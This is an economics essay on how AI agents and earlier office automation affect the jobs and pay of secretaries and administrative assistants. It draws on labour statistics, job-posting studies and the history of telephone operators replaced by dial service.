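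The Bureau converts each measure into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score, so an occupation that scores above 80 percent of the others gets 0.8. It takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the average of the two observed ranks, then uses a clustering program to sort occupations into the four categories based on these two numbers. In 211 of 4,155 cases, a measure has no score for an occupation, so the Bureau estimates one from the other measures and from similar occupations.

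Ranks make five very different measures comparable, but they discard the absolute levels. If AI became twice as capable at every job, no occupation would change category. The categories also don't distinguish between AI that does a task and AI that helps a person do it, a difference that may determine whether an assistant keeps the job. They are best suited to a student choosing between two careers.

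### How a growing industry hides automation

Medical secretaries are the only kind of secretary whose numbers the Bureau expected to grow in its 2024–34 projections, from 850,000 to 885,300. Software could still be replacing their work. An occupation's headcount is the size of each industry multiplied by the occupation's share of its jobs, added up over all industries, so the share can fall for years without the headcount falling if the industry grows fast enough.

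The Bureau expects private healthcare and social assistance to grow by 9.5 percent between 2025 and 2035. If the number of medical secretaries grew at that rate from its 2024 level, it would reach about 931,000 after ten years, some 45,000 more than the Bureau projects. Relative to the size of the industry, their number falls by about 5 percent, close to the 6 percent fall for general secretaries. The 5 percent figure combines two editions of the projections, whose periods differ by a year.

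Automation may not account for all of that 5 percent. More than a quarter of the industry's 2.2 million new jobs are in services for elderly and disabled people, and much of that work is home care, which needs few medical secretaries. When an industry grows mainly through home care, secretaries become a smaller share of its workforce even if every clinic keeps the ones it has.

The same arithmetic applies to the whole economy, where slower job growth will offset less of the fall in assistants' share of jobs. The Bureau's projection implies that general secretaries' share of all US jobs will fall by 9 percent between 2025 and 2035. Total jobs grew by 10.9 percent in the decade to 2025, so an occupation that lost 9 percent of its share would have ended with slightly more jobs than it started with. Total jobs are projected to grow by only 3.5 percent in the decade to 2035, so the same loss of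 share would remove 6 percent of the occupation's jobs. Some of the decline in assistant jobs over the next decade may therefore come from automation whose effect was previously hidden by faster job growth.

### Occupations that were supposed to disappear

Predictions of rapid job loss have a poor record in general. Michael Handel's 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, examined 27 occupations that widely read works on robots and AI had cited as threatened, such as truck drivers, cashiers and customer service representatives. Their combined employment grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than total employment and close to the Bureau's projection of 7.8 percent.

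Of the 669 occupations Handel could follow from 1999 to 2018, only 15 percent shrank by a quarter or more per decade, and those occupations held 9 percent of all jobs in 1999. Secretary jobs declined by 2.5 percent a year, or 22 percent per decade, just short of that threshold. Teller jobs exceeded it at 26 percent, and typist jobs, at 63 percent, were among the fastest-shrinking of all. The sources differ, since Handel uses the employer survey for this comparison, but office work has more than its share of steep declines.

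The 27 occupations did not include secretaries, typists, bookkeeping clerks or tellers, so the study offers little direct evidence about assistants. Its total is reassuring, but the projections for some occupations were far off. The Bureau had expected jobs for reservation and ticket agents to grow by 8 percent between 2008 and 2018, but they fell by 20 percent. It had expected telemarketing jobs to fall by 11 percent, but they fell by half. It underestimated growth in customer service jobs, which was 32 percent rather than the projected 18 percent.

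More recent counts weaken the conclusion further. Handel relied on projections that customer service representatives would lose 2 percent of their 3,018,800 jobs between 2019 and 2029. By 2025 the number had already fallen 12 percent, to 2,666,000. Cashiers and retail salespeople were also below their projected 2029 levels, though online shopping and the pandemic probably explain much of that. Customer service is closer to an assistant's work than those jobs are, since it consists largely of answering telephones and messages, looking things up and filling in forms.

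Handel gives two reasons, besides growing demand and new tasks, why occupations usually shrink more slowly than the machines would allow. People with the same job title do very different work, and employers may prefer to wait for workers to leave, which makes a decline slower and much less visible.

### How much decline departures can absorb

Many secretaries leave the occupation every year to retire, look after family or do something else. In its 2024–34 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected about 358,300 openings a year on 3.45 million jobs, or 10.4 percent, almost all to replace people who leave. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* lists 50,000 openings a year on 502,800 executive assistant jobs, or 10 percent. For the whole office group, the Bureau expects 1.7 million openings a year between 2025 and 2035, or about 9 percent. These figures exclude assistants who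 move to the same job at another firm.

If 10.4 percent of assistants leave each year, employers who want to cut the total by less than that can hire fewer replacements instead of dismissing anyone. The table shows the result per 1,000 assistants.

| Yearly decline in jobs | New hires per 1,000 assistants | Share of leavers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 100% |
| 0.6% (projection for general secretaries) | 98 | 94% |
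| 2.5% (secretaries, 2004–24) | 79 | 76% |
| 5% | 54 | 52% |
| 9.5% (typists, 2004–24) | 9 | 9% |

In principle, then, assistant jobs could decline twice as fast as they have since 2004 without any layoffs. The people harmed would be those who would otherwise have been hired. At the rate of decline of the past twenty years, employers hire about a quarter fewer new assistants than they would if the number of jobs held steady.

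Many secretaries are near retirement age, which makes it easier for the occupation to shrink without layoffs. In 2024, 37 percent of secretaries in the household survey were 55 or older (787,000 of 2.12 million), and 212,000 of those were past 65. Savage gives a slightly lower share, 34 percent, compared with 23 percent for all workers. If everyone who was 55 or older in 2024 retired within ten years and nobody replaced them, retirement alone would shrink the occupation by 4.5 percent a year.

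Departures are less predictable in a single office than across the country. Most assistants work in small groups, and a firm with ten of them has about a one in three chance that none will leave the occupation in a given year. If no one leaves and the firm wants savings from an AI agent within the year, it may have to dismiss someone, even while a nearby hospital is advertising for a secretary. People also leave more readily when other jobs are plentiful. If many employers stopped hiring office staff at once, fewer assistants would quit, and the share leaving each year would fall below 10 percent when employers were relying on those departures.

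A decline through attrition barely shows in the unemployment figures. It appears first in hiring.

### Whether the decline has sped up

The annual rates above compare only two years, so they cannot show whether the fall has accelerated since chatbots appeared. The 2025 household survey does not settle the question either. The number of secretaries fell 11 percent in one year, to 1,881,000, but the number of general office clerks rose by 183,000, "all other" office workers rose by 141,000, and the whole office group grew by 4 percent. Many people counted as secretaries in 2024 were probably counted as office clerks in 2025 while doing the same job. A government shutdown also cancelled the survey's October interviews, and the Bureau warns against strict comparison with other years.

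In the steadier employer survey, general secretaries lost 31,030 jobs, or 1.8 percent, between May 2024 and May 2025, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*. Customer service representatives lost 4.8 percent, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. The article also reports that the 18 occupations the Bureau identified in November 2024 as likely to be affected by AI together lost 0.2 percent of their jobs, or 1.6 percent excluding medical secretaries.

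The 18 occupations have about 10 million jobs, so if those two percentages are both right, medical secretaries must have gained roughly 125,000 jobs that year, or about 15 percent. The Bureau had projected a gain of 35,300 over a whole decade. Healthcare was growing much more slowly than that, and it seems likely that some employers began to report general secretaries in clinics and hospitals as medical secretaries. If so, the 1.8 percent fall for general secretaries overstates the real decline.

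Either way, the employer survey shows no sign that the decline sped up through May 2025. Employment in the 17 occupations without medical secretaries fell by 1.6 percent for the second year running. A few small office occupations shrank very quickly. For example, employment of credit authorisers and clerks has fallen by 26 percent since May 2022.

Job postings are an earlier sign of decline, because an employer that plans to let jobs lapse stops advertising them first. The Dallas Fed compared postings for different occupations in the same industry in Texas, using Anthropic's records of Claude use to estimate the share of each occupation's tasks that AI can automate. Postings fell by 5 percent relative to other jobs by the end of 2023, and by about 8 percent by early 2025, for every additional 10 percentage points of tasks that AI could automate. Firms that existed throughout the period cut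 postings by similar amounts, so the decline does not come from new companies that start with fewer staff. National results were similar. Across all occupations the effect was small, reducing Texas postings by 2.6 percent in 2025.

It could be much larger for office work. If about a third of office tasks are automatable by this measure, and the relationship stays linear over so wide a range, postings for office jobs would have fallen by about a quarter relative to jobs that AI hardly affects. With 10 percent of assistants leaving each year, a quarter fewer hires would add about 2.6 percentage points to the annual decline, roughly doubling it. The employer survey shows no such jump. One possible reason is that the estimate is relative, so postings for other jobs may have risen rather than office postings falling. Another is that firms can fill the same number of posts with fewer advertisements.

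Given the timing, the decline could also have other causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, and two recent papers found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall after that but before ChatGPT was released. Comparing jobs within one industry removes the effect of a slump in that industry, such as technology, but not the effect of all industries cutting back on office staff when interest rates rise.

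Chatbots were the main AI product during most of the period the Dallas Fed studied. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, try to isolate the effect of agents. They use records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models, to measure the share of tokens (word fragments, the usual unit of AI use) in responses that end with the model calling another program. That share rose from 8.5 percent in September 2025 to 76.8 percent a year later.

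The economists then measure how each company's share price moves in weeks when this use of agents grows quickly, after allowing for movements in the whole stock market. They treat that as the company's exposure to agents and compare it with 34.8 million later job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies. Companies one standard deviation more exposed than average had 2.1 percent lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.2 percent lower growth over nine months.

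As a check, Borri and colleagues fixed each company's exposure to AI agents at its level just before 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code, its programming agent. More and less exposed companies had advertised at similar rates before the release. Afterwards the more exposed ones advertised less in every month, and the gap reached 4.7 percent over six months. Jobs below senior level account for the fall, and the estimate for senior jobs is not statistically significant. Advertisements that asked for skill with AI tools hardly changed. Exposure to AI in general was not significantly related to postings once they controlled for exposure to agents. That is consistent with Liu and Webber, who found almost no effect of AI adoption on advertising up to November 2025.

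This is the best evidence so far that agents affect hiring, but the paper does not give separate results for assistants. About a third of the sampled tokens went to programming, so software jobs may drive part of the result. The measure of exposure also reflects what investors believe. A company already planning to cut staff may tell shareholders a story about agents, and its share price would then move with agent use for a reason that has little to do with the software. Fixing exposure before the release reduces this problem but does not remove it. The largest effect by industry was in health, at 7.5 percent over six months. If medical secretaries are part of that, agents are starting to reduce hiring even in the one branch of the occupation that is growing.

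SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief by Stanford University economists, gives reasons to doubt that AI is causing job losses. They find that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Firms that bought AI for their staff increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years. A weak job market for everyone would also explain the job losses blamed on AI. Total employment in the household survey fell by 0.4 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker*.

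The brief is convincing about the economy as a whole but weaker on occupations that shrink by attrition, because only people who are looking for work count as unemployed. A secretary who retires at 64 and is not replaced is not counted, and neither is a school leaver who takes a shop job instead of an office job. Unemployment among office and administrative workers was 4 percent in June 2026, up from 3.6 percent a year earlier but still below the national rate. That is about what we would expect if jobs were disappearing through unfilled vacancies. SIEPR reports that human resources executives see AI's effects mainly in merged roles and in posts they decide not to fill. It also accepts that AI may explain part of the weak market for young graduates, for whom payroll records show falling employment in jobs exposed to AI.

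The May 2025 employer survey came too early to capture any of the later change, since responses that call other programs then made up only 15 percent of tokens on OpenRouter. The May 2026 survey will be the first to cover a period when agents were widely used. The Bureau published last year's results in mid-May, so the next should appear in spring 2027.

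## What automation did to the pay of those who stayed

Since about 1980 computers have cut employment in jobs made up largely of routine tasks, meaning work that follows explicit rules, such as filing or checking a ledger against a bank statement. Pay in these jobs has often held steady or risen, even though pay should fall when employers need fewer workers of a given kind. Between 1980 and 2018 the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States fell by nearly a third, while their average hourly pay rose by 39 percent after inflation.

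Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over as well as how many. Earlier models treat every automated task as lost work for the people who did it, so they cannot easily explain why two equally automated jobs ended up with very different pay.

### The hardest task left in the job

Expertise here means the ability to do tasks that need training or experience. Autor and Thompson assume that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, but not the reverse. They also assume that when machines do some of the tasks in a job, one person must do all the rest. In their example, managing receipts for an expense claim isn't a career in itself, but a professional can't easily hand the task over, because only the traveller knows why she spent the money.

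The hardest task that still needs a person therefore determines who can hold the job. When a machine takes over the easy tasks, the worker produces more and still has few competitors, so her pay rises. When it takes over the hard ones, people without the training can apply, so employment rises and pay falls. The same task can be hard in one job and easy in another. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that proofreading is expert work for an editorial assistant and a minor chore for a professor.

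In the formal model, tasks run from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty, and workers are spread evenly along the same scale. If a job's hardest task is at *h* = 0.8, only the top fifth of workers can do the job. Each job also contains an amount θ × (1 − *h*) of generic tasks, which anyone can do and machines never do. With θ at 1.5, the value Autor and Thompson use in their charts, this job has 0.3 units of generic tasks and 0.8 units of expert tasks, for a total of 1.1. Machines do every expert task up to a point *I*, which rises over time.

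| Machines do tasks up to | Machines' share of the job | Expert tasks left | Who can do the job | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36% | 0.4 to 0.8 | Top fifth of workers | Rising |
| 0.7 | 64% | 0.7 to 0.8 | Top fifth of workers | Higher still |
| 0.8 | 73% | None | Anyone | Drops to the pay of unskilled work |

In a job that depends on one hard task, pay rises while software takes over the other tasks, then drops suddenly when software can do the hard one too. Even years of rising pay would not mean that the job was safe. Real jobs rarely depend on a single task, so the drop would probably be more gradual.

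### Bookkeepers and stock clerks

In their main example, Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose work was largely routine in 1980. The figures come from the census and its later yearly survey, and pay is adjusted for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their average hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
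| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their average hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Stock clerks earned 9 percent more than bookkeepers in 1980, but by 2018 bookkeepers earned 46 percent more. Software had taken over the bookkeepers' simpler work, such as recording transactions, and left them the problems that needed specialised knowledge. It had taken over the stock clerks' tasks that needed training, calculating prices and keeping the inventory, and left them counting, weighing and shelving.

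Online shopping must have added to the number of stock clerks too. Amazon, which pioneered the inventory systems that simplified their work, became the country's second-largest private employer. But extra demand alone would have raised their pay. Instead, pay fell while employment nearly tripled, which suggests that many more people had become able to do the job.

The model explains the loss of half a million bookkeeping jobs less well. In its formal version, employment in a job stays constant as long as the job still needs expertise, and falls only relative to jobs that no longer do. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible explanation, that firms wanted only a limited amount of bookkeeping, but they exclude it from their model by assuming a demand elasticity above one. If demand was saturated, software that doubled a clerk's output would have halved the number of clerks needed,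 however many people were qualified.

Saturated demand can explain the lost jobs, but by itself it would have pushed pay down. Average pay could still have risen if the clerks who left were mostly the lower-paid ones. It seems most likely that firms had little use for extra bookkeeping and kept the clerks who could sort out problems. The explanation matters to anyone considering a training course, which would lead to a well-paid job if qualified people were scarce but would mainly add to the competition if the work had run out.

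### Rare words as a sign of expertise

To compare more than one pair of occupations, Autor and Thompson had to score the expertise in every job. They reasoned that specialists develop terms that outsiders seldom meet, so a description containing rare words, especially words that mostly occur in one subject, probably describes expert work. They took word frequencies from a guide to 60,000 samples of school and college reading. "Luminance", for example, is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". They averaged the scores of the words in each task, then averaged the task scores for each job. Some rare words, such as "mop", don't indicate expertise, so they adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that fourth-graders know.

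They then compared the Labor Department's job descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. They used a language model to turn each task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a 1977 task and a 2018 task in the same occupation had similar enough numbers, they counted the task as retained. They counted the rest as removed or added. For file clerks, they counted punching data onto cards as removed and entering data into computer systems as added. Many clerks would call that the same task on a newer machine, so the method may overstate how much some jobs changed.

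Across 303 occupations, a rise in expertise of one standard deviation went with an 18 percent rise in pay between 1980 and 2018. This held whether expertise rose because easy tasks disappeared or because hard ones arrived. Employment fell by about 5 percent over a decade for each rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation. Separately, occupations that gained 10 percent more tasks had about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more workers.

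These results support the theory, but the effect on a typical office job was small. Expertise rose more in clerical and administrative work than in any of the other 11 broad groups, but only by about 0.03 standard deviations a decade, which predicts a pay rise of about 2 percent over 38 years. Clerical pay grew by about 4 percent a decade, compared with 6 percent for all workers. Changes in expertise alone account for less than 4 percent of the variation in pay growth between occupations.

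The measure probably also misses much of what a good assistant knows. Autor and Thompson found that it fails for managers, whose job descriptions use plain phrases such as "prepare plans". Among managers, higher scores went with lower pay. Learning which callers an executive will always speak to takes years, but a job description would probably call this "answering telephones".

A further test comes closer to showing cause. Autor and Thompson used another language model to identify routine tasks, and found that their share fell from half in 1977 to a third in 2018. They then calculated how losing all its routine tasks would have changed each occupation's expertise score. Relative to other jobs, pay rose in occupations where this calculation predicted a gain in expertise and fell where it predicted a loss.

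This test leaves out typists and bank tellers because all of their listed tasks were routine, which left nothing to score. Four other occupations shrank so fast that they distort the results for employment, and two of them, telephone operators and office machine operators, were office jobs. The link between rising expertise and falling employment is statistically significant only without those four, while the link between rising expertise and pay holds either way. So the model is a better guide for jobs that mix easy and hard tasks, such as an assistant's, than for jobs that a machine can take over completely.

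### Office software and the value of a degree

Many things besides software changed office pay between 1980 and 2018. Dillender and Forsythe studied a shorter period and only office and administrative support jobs. They used more than eight million job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016, and counted how many of 69 kinds of software each one mentioned.

Employers that asked for more software also asked for better-qualified people. Each extra kind of software made an advertisement 1.6 percentage points more likely to state an education requirement. Among advertisements that stated one, those listing more software were more likely to require a degree. When a firm added software to a job it had advertised before, it also asked for about 0.12 more years of experience for each kind. Dillender and Forsythe found that among firms that had mentioned no software in 2007 or 2010, education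 requirements were already rising a little but jumped in the year a firm first asked for software.

The jobs also became broader. Advertisements that listed more software also listed more legal, accounting and personnel work, more research and writing, and slightly more typing and copying. Employers kept the simple duties, at least on paper, but online advertisements have unlimited room to list duties and do not show how much time each one took. In Autor and Thompson's terms, these employers added hard tasks to the job, which should raise pay even if the easy tasks remain.

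The advertisements contained no pay data, so Dillender and Forsythe used census surveys of local areas. They predicted each area's use of office software from its mix of industries in 2000 and from national trends, much as Rashid predicted the spread of typists. The table shows the effect on annual pay of one standard deviation more software, roughly the difference between a typical area and one that uses more than five in six others. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two versions of the prediction.

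| Workers | Change in annual pay |
|---|---|
| Office support, with a degree | +3.4% to +3.8% |
| Office support, without a degree | −1.8%, not statistically significant |
| Other jobs, with a degree | −2.3%, or −1.0% and not statistically significant |
| Other jobs, without a degree | About −4% |

The same increase in software reduced office support's share of local employment by about one percentage point, or 7 percent of those jobs. It also raised the share of office workers with degrees by 2.5 to 2.8 points, from an average of 15 percent. The clearest losses were outside the office, where Dillender and Forsythe suggest that people who would otherwise have become office workers competed for jobs such as food preparation and healthcare support. Office workers without degrees may have lost a little pay, but they did better than similar people in other jobs.

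The gain for graduates is moderate, and some of the evidence for it is fragile. When Dillender and Forsythe excluded areas with more than a million people, office workers' lead over other workers shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Annual pay also depends on hours, so part of the gain could come from longer working weeks.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that secretaries had gained skill and responsibility without a matching rise in status or earnings. This is plausible where extra duties arrived gradually and the job title stayed the same, because an assistant who takes on invoices one year and hiring paperwork the next may never have a clear moment to ask for a raise.

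### Current pay, and how averages mislead

The median pay for office and administrative support workers was $47,450 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Assistants' median pay was almost the same a year earlier, at $47,460, but their pay varied widely, as O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 43-6014.00* and *National Wages 43-6011.00* show for 2024.

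| | Lowest tenth earn at most | Median | Highest tenth earn at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistants | $31,600 | $46,290 | $64,150 |
| Executive assistants | $48,300 | $74,260 | $107,710 |

At least nine in ten executive assistants earn more than the median general assistant. The gap between the two medians, about $28,000, is a rough measure of what employers pay for experience, but it also reflects the kinds of firm that employ each group.

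Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if the lowest-paid workers leave. The lowest-paid quarter of general assistants earn $37,770 or less. If all of them left and nobody else's pay changed, the occupation's median pay would rise about 10 percent, from $46,290 to about $51,000.

This could explain part of the bookkeepers' pay gains. If their pay was spread out similarly, losing the lowest-paid 31 percent would have raised their median by about 13 percent. Their average pay rose by 39 percent while the average for all workers rose by about a quarter, so bookkeepers gained some 11 percent relative to all workers. In the extreme case where only the lowest-paid bookkeepers left, their departure could explain that entire relative gain. Autor and Thompson tried to separate the effect of a changing workforce from changes in what people in the same job earned. Both seemed to matter,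 but the estimates were too imprecise to show how much.

Dillender and Forsythe's results are less vulnerable to this problem. They recalculated office pay while holding each area's mix of sex, race, age and education at its 2000 level, and the results hardly changed. But that adjustment does not cover experience or ability. An employer that replaces a beginner with someone of the same age and education who has ten years of office experience will pay more, and the increase will look like a raise in the figures.

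Departures could also lower average pay. Many assistants are close to retirement. If they are the better-paid ones and employers don't replace them, the average will fall even if the pay of those who stay doesn't change.

### If AI agents take the routine work

AI agents might transcribe meetings, book trips and file documents, leaving assistants to decide who gets the boss's time and handle people who are upset about it. This would resemble what happened to bookkeepers. Few people can do the remaining work well, so pay would probably rise for assistants who keep their jobs, and employers would probably ask for more experience.

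In an invented example, a firm has five assistants, each paid $50,000, who spend a third of their time on work that needs judgement. If agents do the rest, about 67 hours a week of judgement work remain, enough for two assistants. The firm keeps two and pays them $65,000 each. Average pay rises by 30 percent, but total spending on assistants falls by almost half, from $250,000 to $130,000.

Even the $65,000 is uncertain, because the three assistants who lost their jobs are also experts. In Autor and Thompson's model, nobody in an expert job loses it while the job still needs expertise, so no unemployed experts compete for the work. If demand for assistants is saturated, unemployed experts will compete for it, and an employer can offer the old salary to someone with ten years' experience. Those who stay are protected mainly by their knowledge of a particular boss and office, which a newcomer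 would need time to acquire.

Any gain in pay may also be temporary. Autor and Thompson note that in chess and Go, teams of people and computers briefly beat both people and computers playing alone, until the programs improved. Similarly, an assistant's pay could rise as agents took over the easier work, then fall once agents could also handle the harder decisions.

### If AI agents take the judgement

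Agents might instead learn from years of a manager's email which requests to refuse, and write the refusals tactfully. The assistant would then check the agent's work, greet visitors, set up rooms and run errands. Someone with no office experience could learn this quickly, so the pay of executive assistants would fall towards that of general assistants. Some evidence already suggests that AI can pass on expertise. Autor and Thompson cite research on customer service in which AI tools substantially improved junior staff's performance by helping them master the job sooner.

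Under the model, lower pay for assistants would also lead to more hiring, as it did for stock clerks. That seems less likely here because warehouses needed people to move a growing volume of goods, while an office has a limited number of visitors and parcels, and managers can check their own agents' work. Pay and employment could therefore fall together, which the model does not predict for a job that has become easier to enter.

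Assistants' pay will depend largely on how hard it is to check the agents' work. If an agent moves a meeting into an hour that the finance director keeps free, only someone who knows her habits will notice. Catching mistakes of this kind takes nearly as much expertise as assistants needed before, and employers will have to pay for it unless agents' mistakes are rare or obvious to anyone.

The effect of automation on pay matters less for general assistants than for executive assistants. General assistants' work is quick to learn and has always been easy to enter, so their pay probably depends mostly on what people with similar schooling can earn elsewhere. Their main risk is losing the job. Legal and medical secretaries are in between, because they train for longer, but largely in terminology that language models can already handle.

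Pay could also rise for experienced assistants and fall for new ones. Autor and Thompson expect AI to raise the pay of senior software engineers, for whom routine code is a chore, and to lower the pay of beginners, who were hired mainly to write it. Likewise, writing minutes and planning travel may be the most valuable work a new assistant can do, but only an interruption for an experienced one. Average pay for all assistants could then stay flat even though pay had changed for both groups.

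### Telling the two apart

| Evidence | Agents take the routine work | Agents take the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Ask for more experience | Ask for less experience |
| New assistants' previous jobs | Mostly other assistant jobs | Often shops, restaurants or reception desks |
| Starting pay for the same job title | Rises | Falls |
| Gap between executive and general pay | Widens | Narrows |

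Total jobs and average pay are the easiest figures to obtain but among the least useful here. A fall in employment with a rise in average pay could mean either that agents had taken over the routine work or that demand had simply fallen and the lowest-paid assistants had left first. The best evidence would be payroll records that follow the same assistants from year to year, together with the starting pay of the people hired to replace those who leave.

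So far, the pay of executive assistants has not clearly risen or fallen relative to other occupations. WageDex, a website that republishes the Bureau's wage figures, reports that their median pay rose from $60,890 in May 2019 to $76,590 in May 2025. That is an increase of 25.8 percent before inflation, compared with 24.5 percent for the median occupation. Offices had no AI agents for most of those six years.

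## What happened to displaced workers, new entrants and women

An occupation's pay figures leave out everyone who has left it. Those people are hard to trace, particularly in old census records, because most American women changed their names when they married. Despite this difficulty, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) follows telephone operators after dial telephones replaced them. It also studies the young women who started work after the jobs had gone, who fared much better than the displaced operators.

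### The switch to dial, city by city

About 2 percent of American working women were telephone operators in 1920. Many more did the work at some time in their lives, because up to 40 percent of operators left each year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900 was once an operator. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, so their study is almost entirely about white women.

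AT&T took decades to install dial service, and similar cities switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. They focused on smaller cities because large ones changed over one exchange at a time, which makes the effect harder to date.

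Cities that switched were larger and richer than the rest, so the economists controlled for population in each census year. They also checked that young women's employment, schooling and marriage had been changing similarly in both groups of cities before the switch. AT&T might still have automated where workers were scarce and other jobs plentiful, which would make the effects look milder than they were. But the results did not change when the economists also controlled for the expected growth of each city's industries.

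The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched, and it did not recover. Operators still handled long-distance and information calls, which took experience, so the jobs lost were mostly for beginners and the occupation aged quickly. The census totals imply that the telephone industry had about 108,000 young, white, American-born women as operators in 1930 and 42,000 in 1940, while the number of other operators rose from 74,000 to 110,000.

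### Operators ten years later

Feigenbaum and Gross tracked individual women using FamilySearch, a public website where people build family trees and attach old records to their ancestors. A user who knows her grandmother's maiden and married names can connect the census entries under both. The economists found some 27,000 operators in two successive censuses this way, about 17 percent of those they looked for.

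They matched these operators with working women from the same neighbourhood, of similar age and the same race and marital status. They asked whether operators did worse relative to these neighbours in cities that had switched than in cities that had not. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all working women in a city, such as a factory closing. The table shows the effect of the switch ten years later, in percentage points.

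| Outcome | All ages | 16 to 20 | 21 to 25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator at a telephone company | −8.7 | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| Working at all | −4.2 | −4.1 | −2.6 (not significant) | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, among those working | +10.5 | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

The effects look small partly because most young operators would have left the job within ten years anyway. Women over 25 were much more likely to have made a career of it, and they were hurt most. About half of those the switch pushed out of the job were not working at all ten years later. Few found other work at the telephone company, and operators over 20 became more likely to move to another town.

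Operators who were still working after ten years were in occupations that paid 5 to 6 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have held. Only about four in ten of the women in the comparison were still working by then, so a 4-point fall in that share is a drop of roughly a tenth. Together the two effects imply that the average operator in a city that switched earned about 15 percent less a decade later. The estimate is crude because the 1920 and 1930 censuses did not record wages, and the pay figures are 1940 medians for each occupation.

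A census taken every ten years also misses what happened in between. In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the US Labor Department reported on 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had work elsewhere, including 10 in shops, 8 in clerical jobs and 7 on private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

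Family trees may over-represent women whose children and grandchildren care about genealogy. Feigenbaum and Gross weighted the sample to resemble all operators, and their chance of finding a woman did not depend on whether her city had switched. The sample is probably good enough for comparing cities, but less so for describing operators in general.

### The women who would have been operators

Young women in cities that had switched were as likely to have a job as those in cities that had not, and they did not stay in school longer or marry earlier. The best estimate of the change in their employment is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is fairly wide. It just includes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs, so some lasting harm remains possible.

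The table shows how the jobs of working white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 changed after a switch.

| Occupation | Change in share of jobs, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 (not significant) |
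| Other office clerks | −0.26 (not significant) |

After automation cut switchboard jobs, women in their early twenties went into secretarial and restaurant work in about equal numbers, and the typical pay of their occupations did not fall. Teenage girls went mainly into restaurant work, and their occupations paid about 2 percent less.

Feigenbaum and Gross considered several possible reasons why other jobs appeared. Lower wages could have encouraged employers to hire, but wages in 1940 were not clearly lower, although the data could not rule out a change of up to 10 percent in either direction. The women could have taken jobs from other groups, but their share of the growing occupations did not rise. Better telephone service could have made other businesses more productive, but telephone rates usually went up after the switch to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and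 a half per telephone each year.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the most likely explanation is that employers found new work for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring so many. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For instance, a doctor who wanted a stenographer to take patient notes no longer had to compete with AT&T for one. An earlier version of the paper also found more classified advertisements for secretarial and restaurant jobs after cities switched. This evidence is indirect because there are no records of why employers hired, but it fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea that new tasks can restore demand for workers.

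In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch. The effect was also worse in manufacturing cities, where most jobs went to men. Young women's recovery depended on whether other employers in their city wanted to hire them.

### What decline costs over a career

Operators lost their jobs almost overnight, while most office occupations have shrunk over decades. In *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) estimated how much this slower decline hurt workers in Sweden. Swedish government records cover the whole population, so they could follow people whatever work they moved to.

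People may avoid an occupation they expect to shrink, and those who enter it anyway may differ from other workers. Edin and colleagues therefore used employment forecasts to separate foreseeable declines from unforeseeable ones. They then compared workers in the shrinking occupations with similar workers in other occupations, adjusting for differences in skill.

Workers whose occupations declined lost at most 2 to 5 percent of average total earnings between 1986 and 2013. Over those 28 years, that equals about 7 to 17 months of average pay. Some of the loss came from lower pay while employed, and the rest from fewer years of work and more time in unemployment or retraining. People who started near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale lost considerably more.

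The average loss is reassuringly smaller than the operators' losses suggest. When an occupation declines gradually, people have time to leave for a good job, and many are never dismissed. But these estimates cover declining occupations of all kinds, not only office work, and Sweden spends much more public money on retraining than the United States does, so American assistants could lose more in a similar decline. The Swedish pattern also suggests that general assistants near the bottom of the pay range are at greater risk than their better-paid colleagues, even those with the same job title.

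### Women's employment and the typist of fifty

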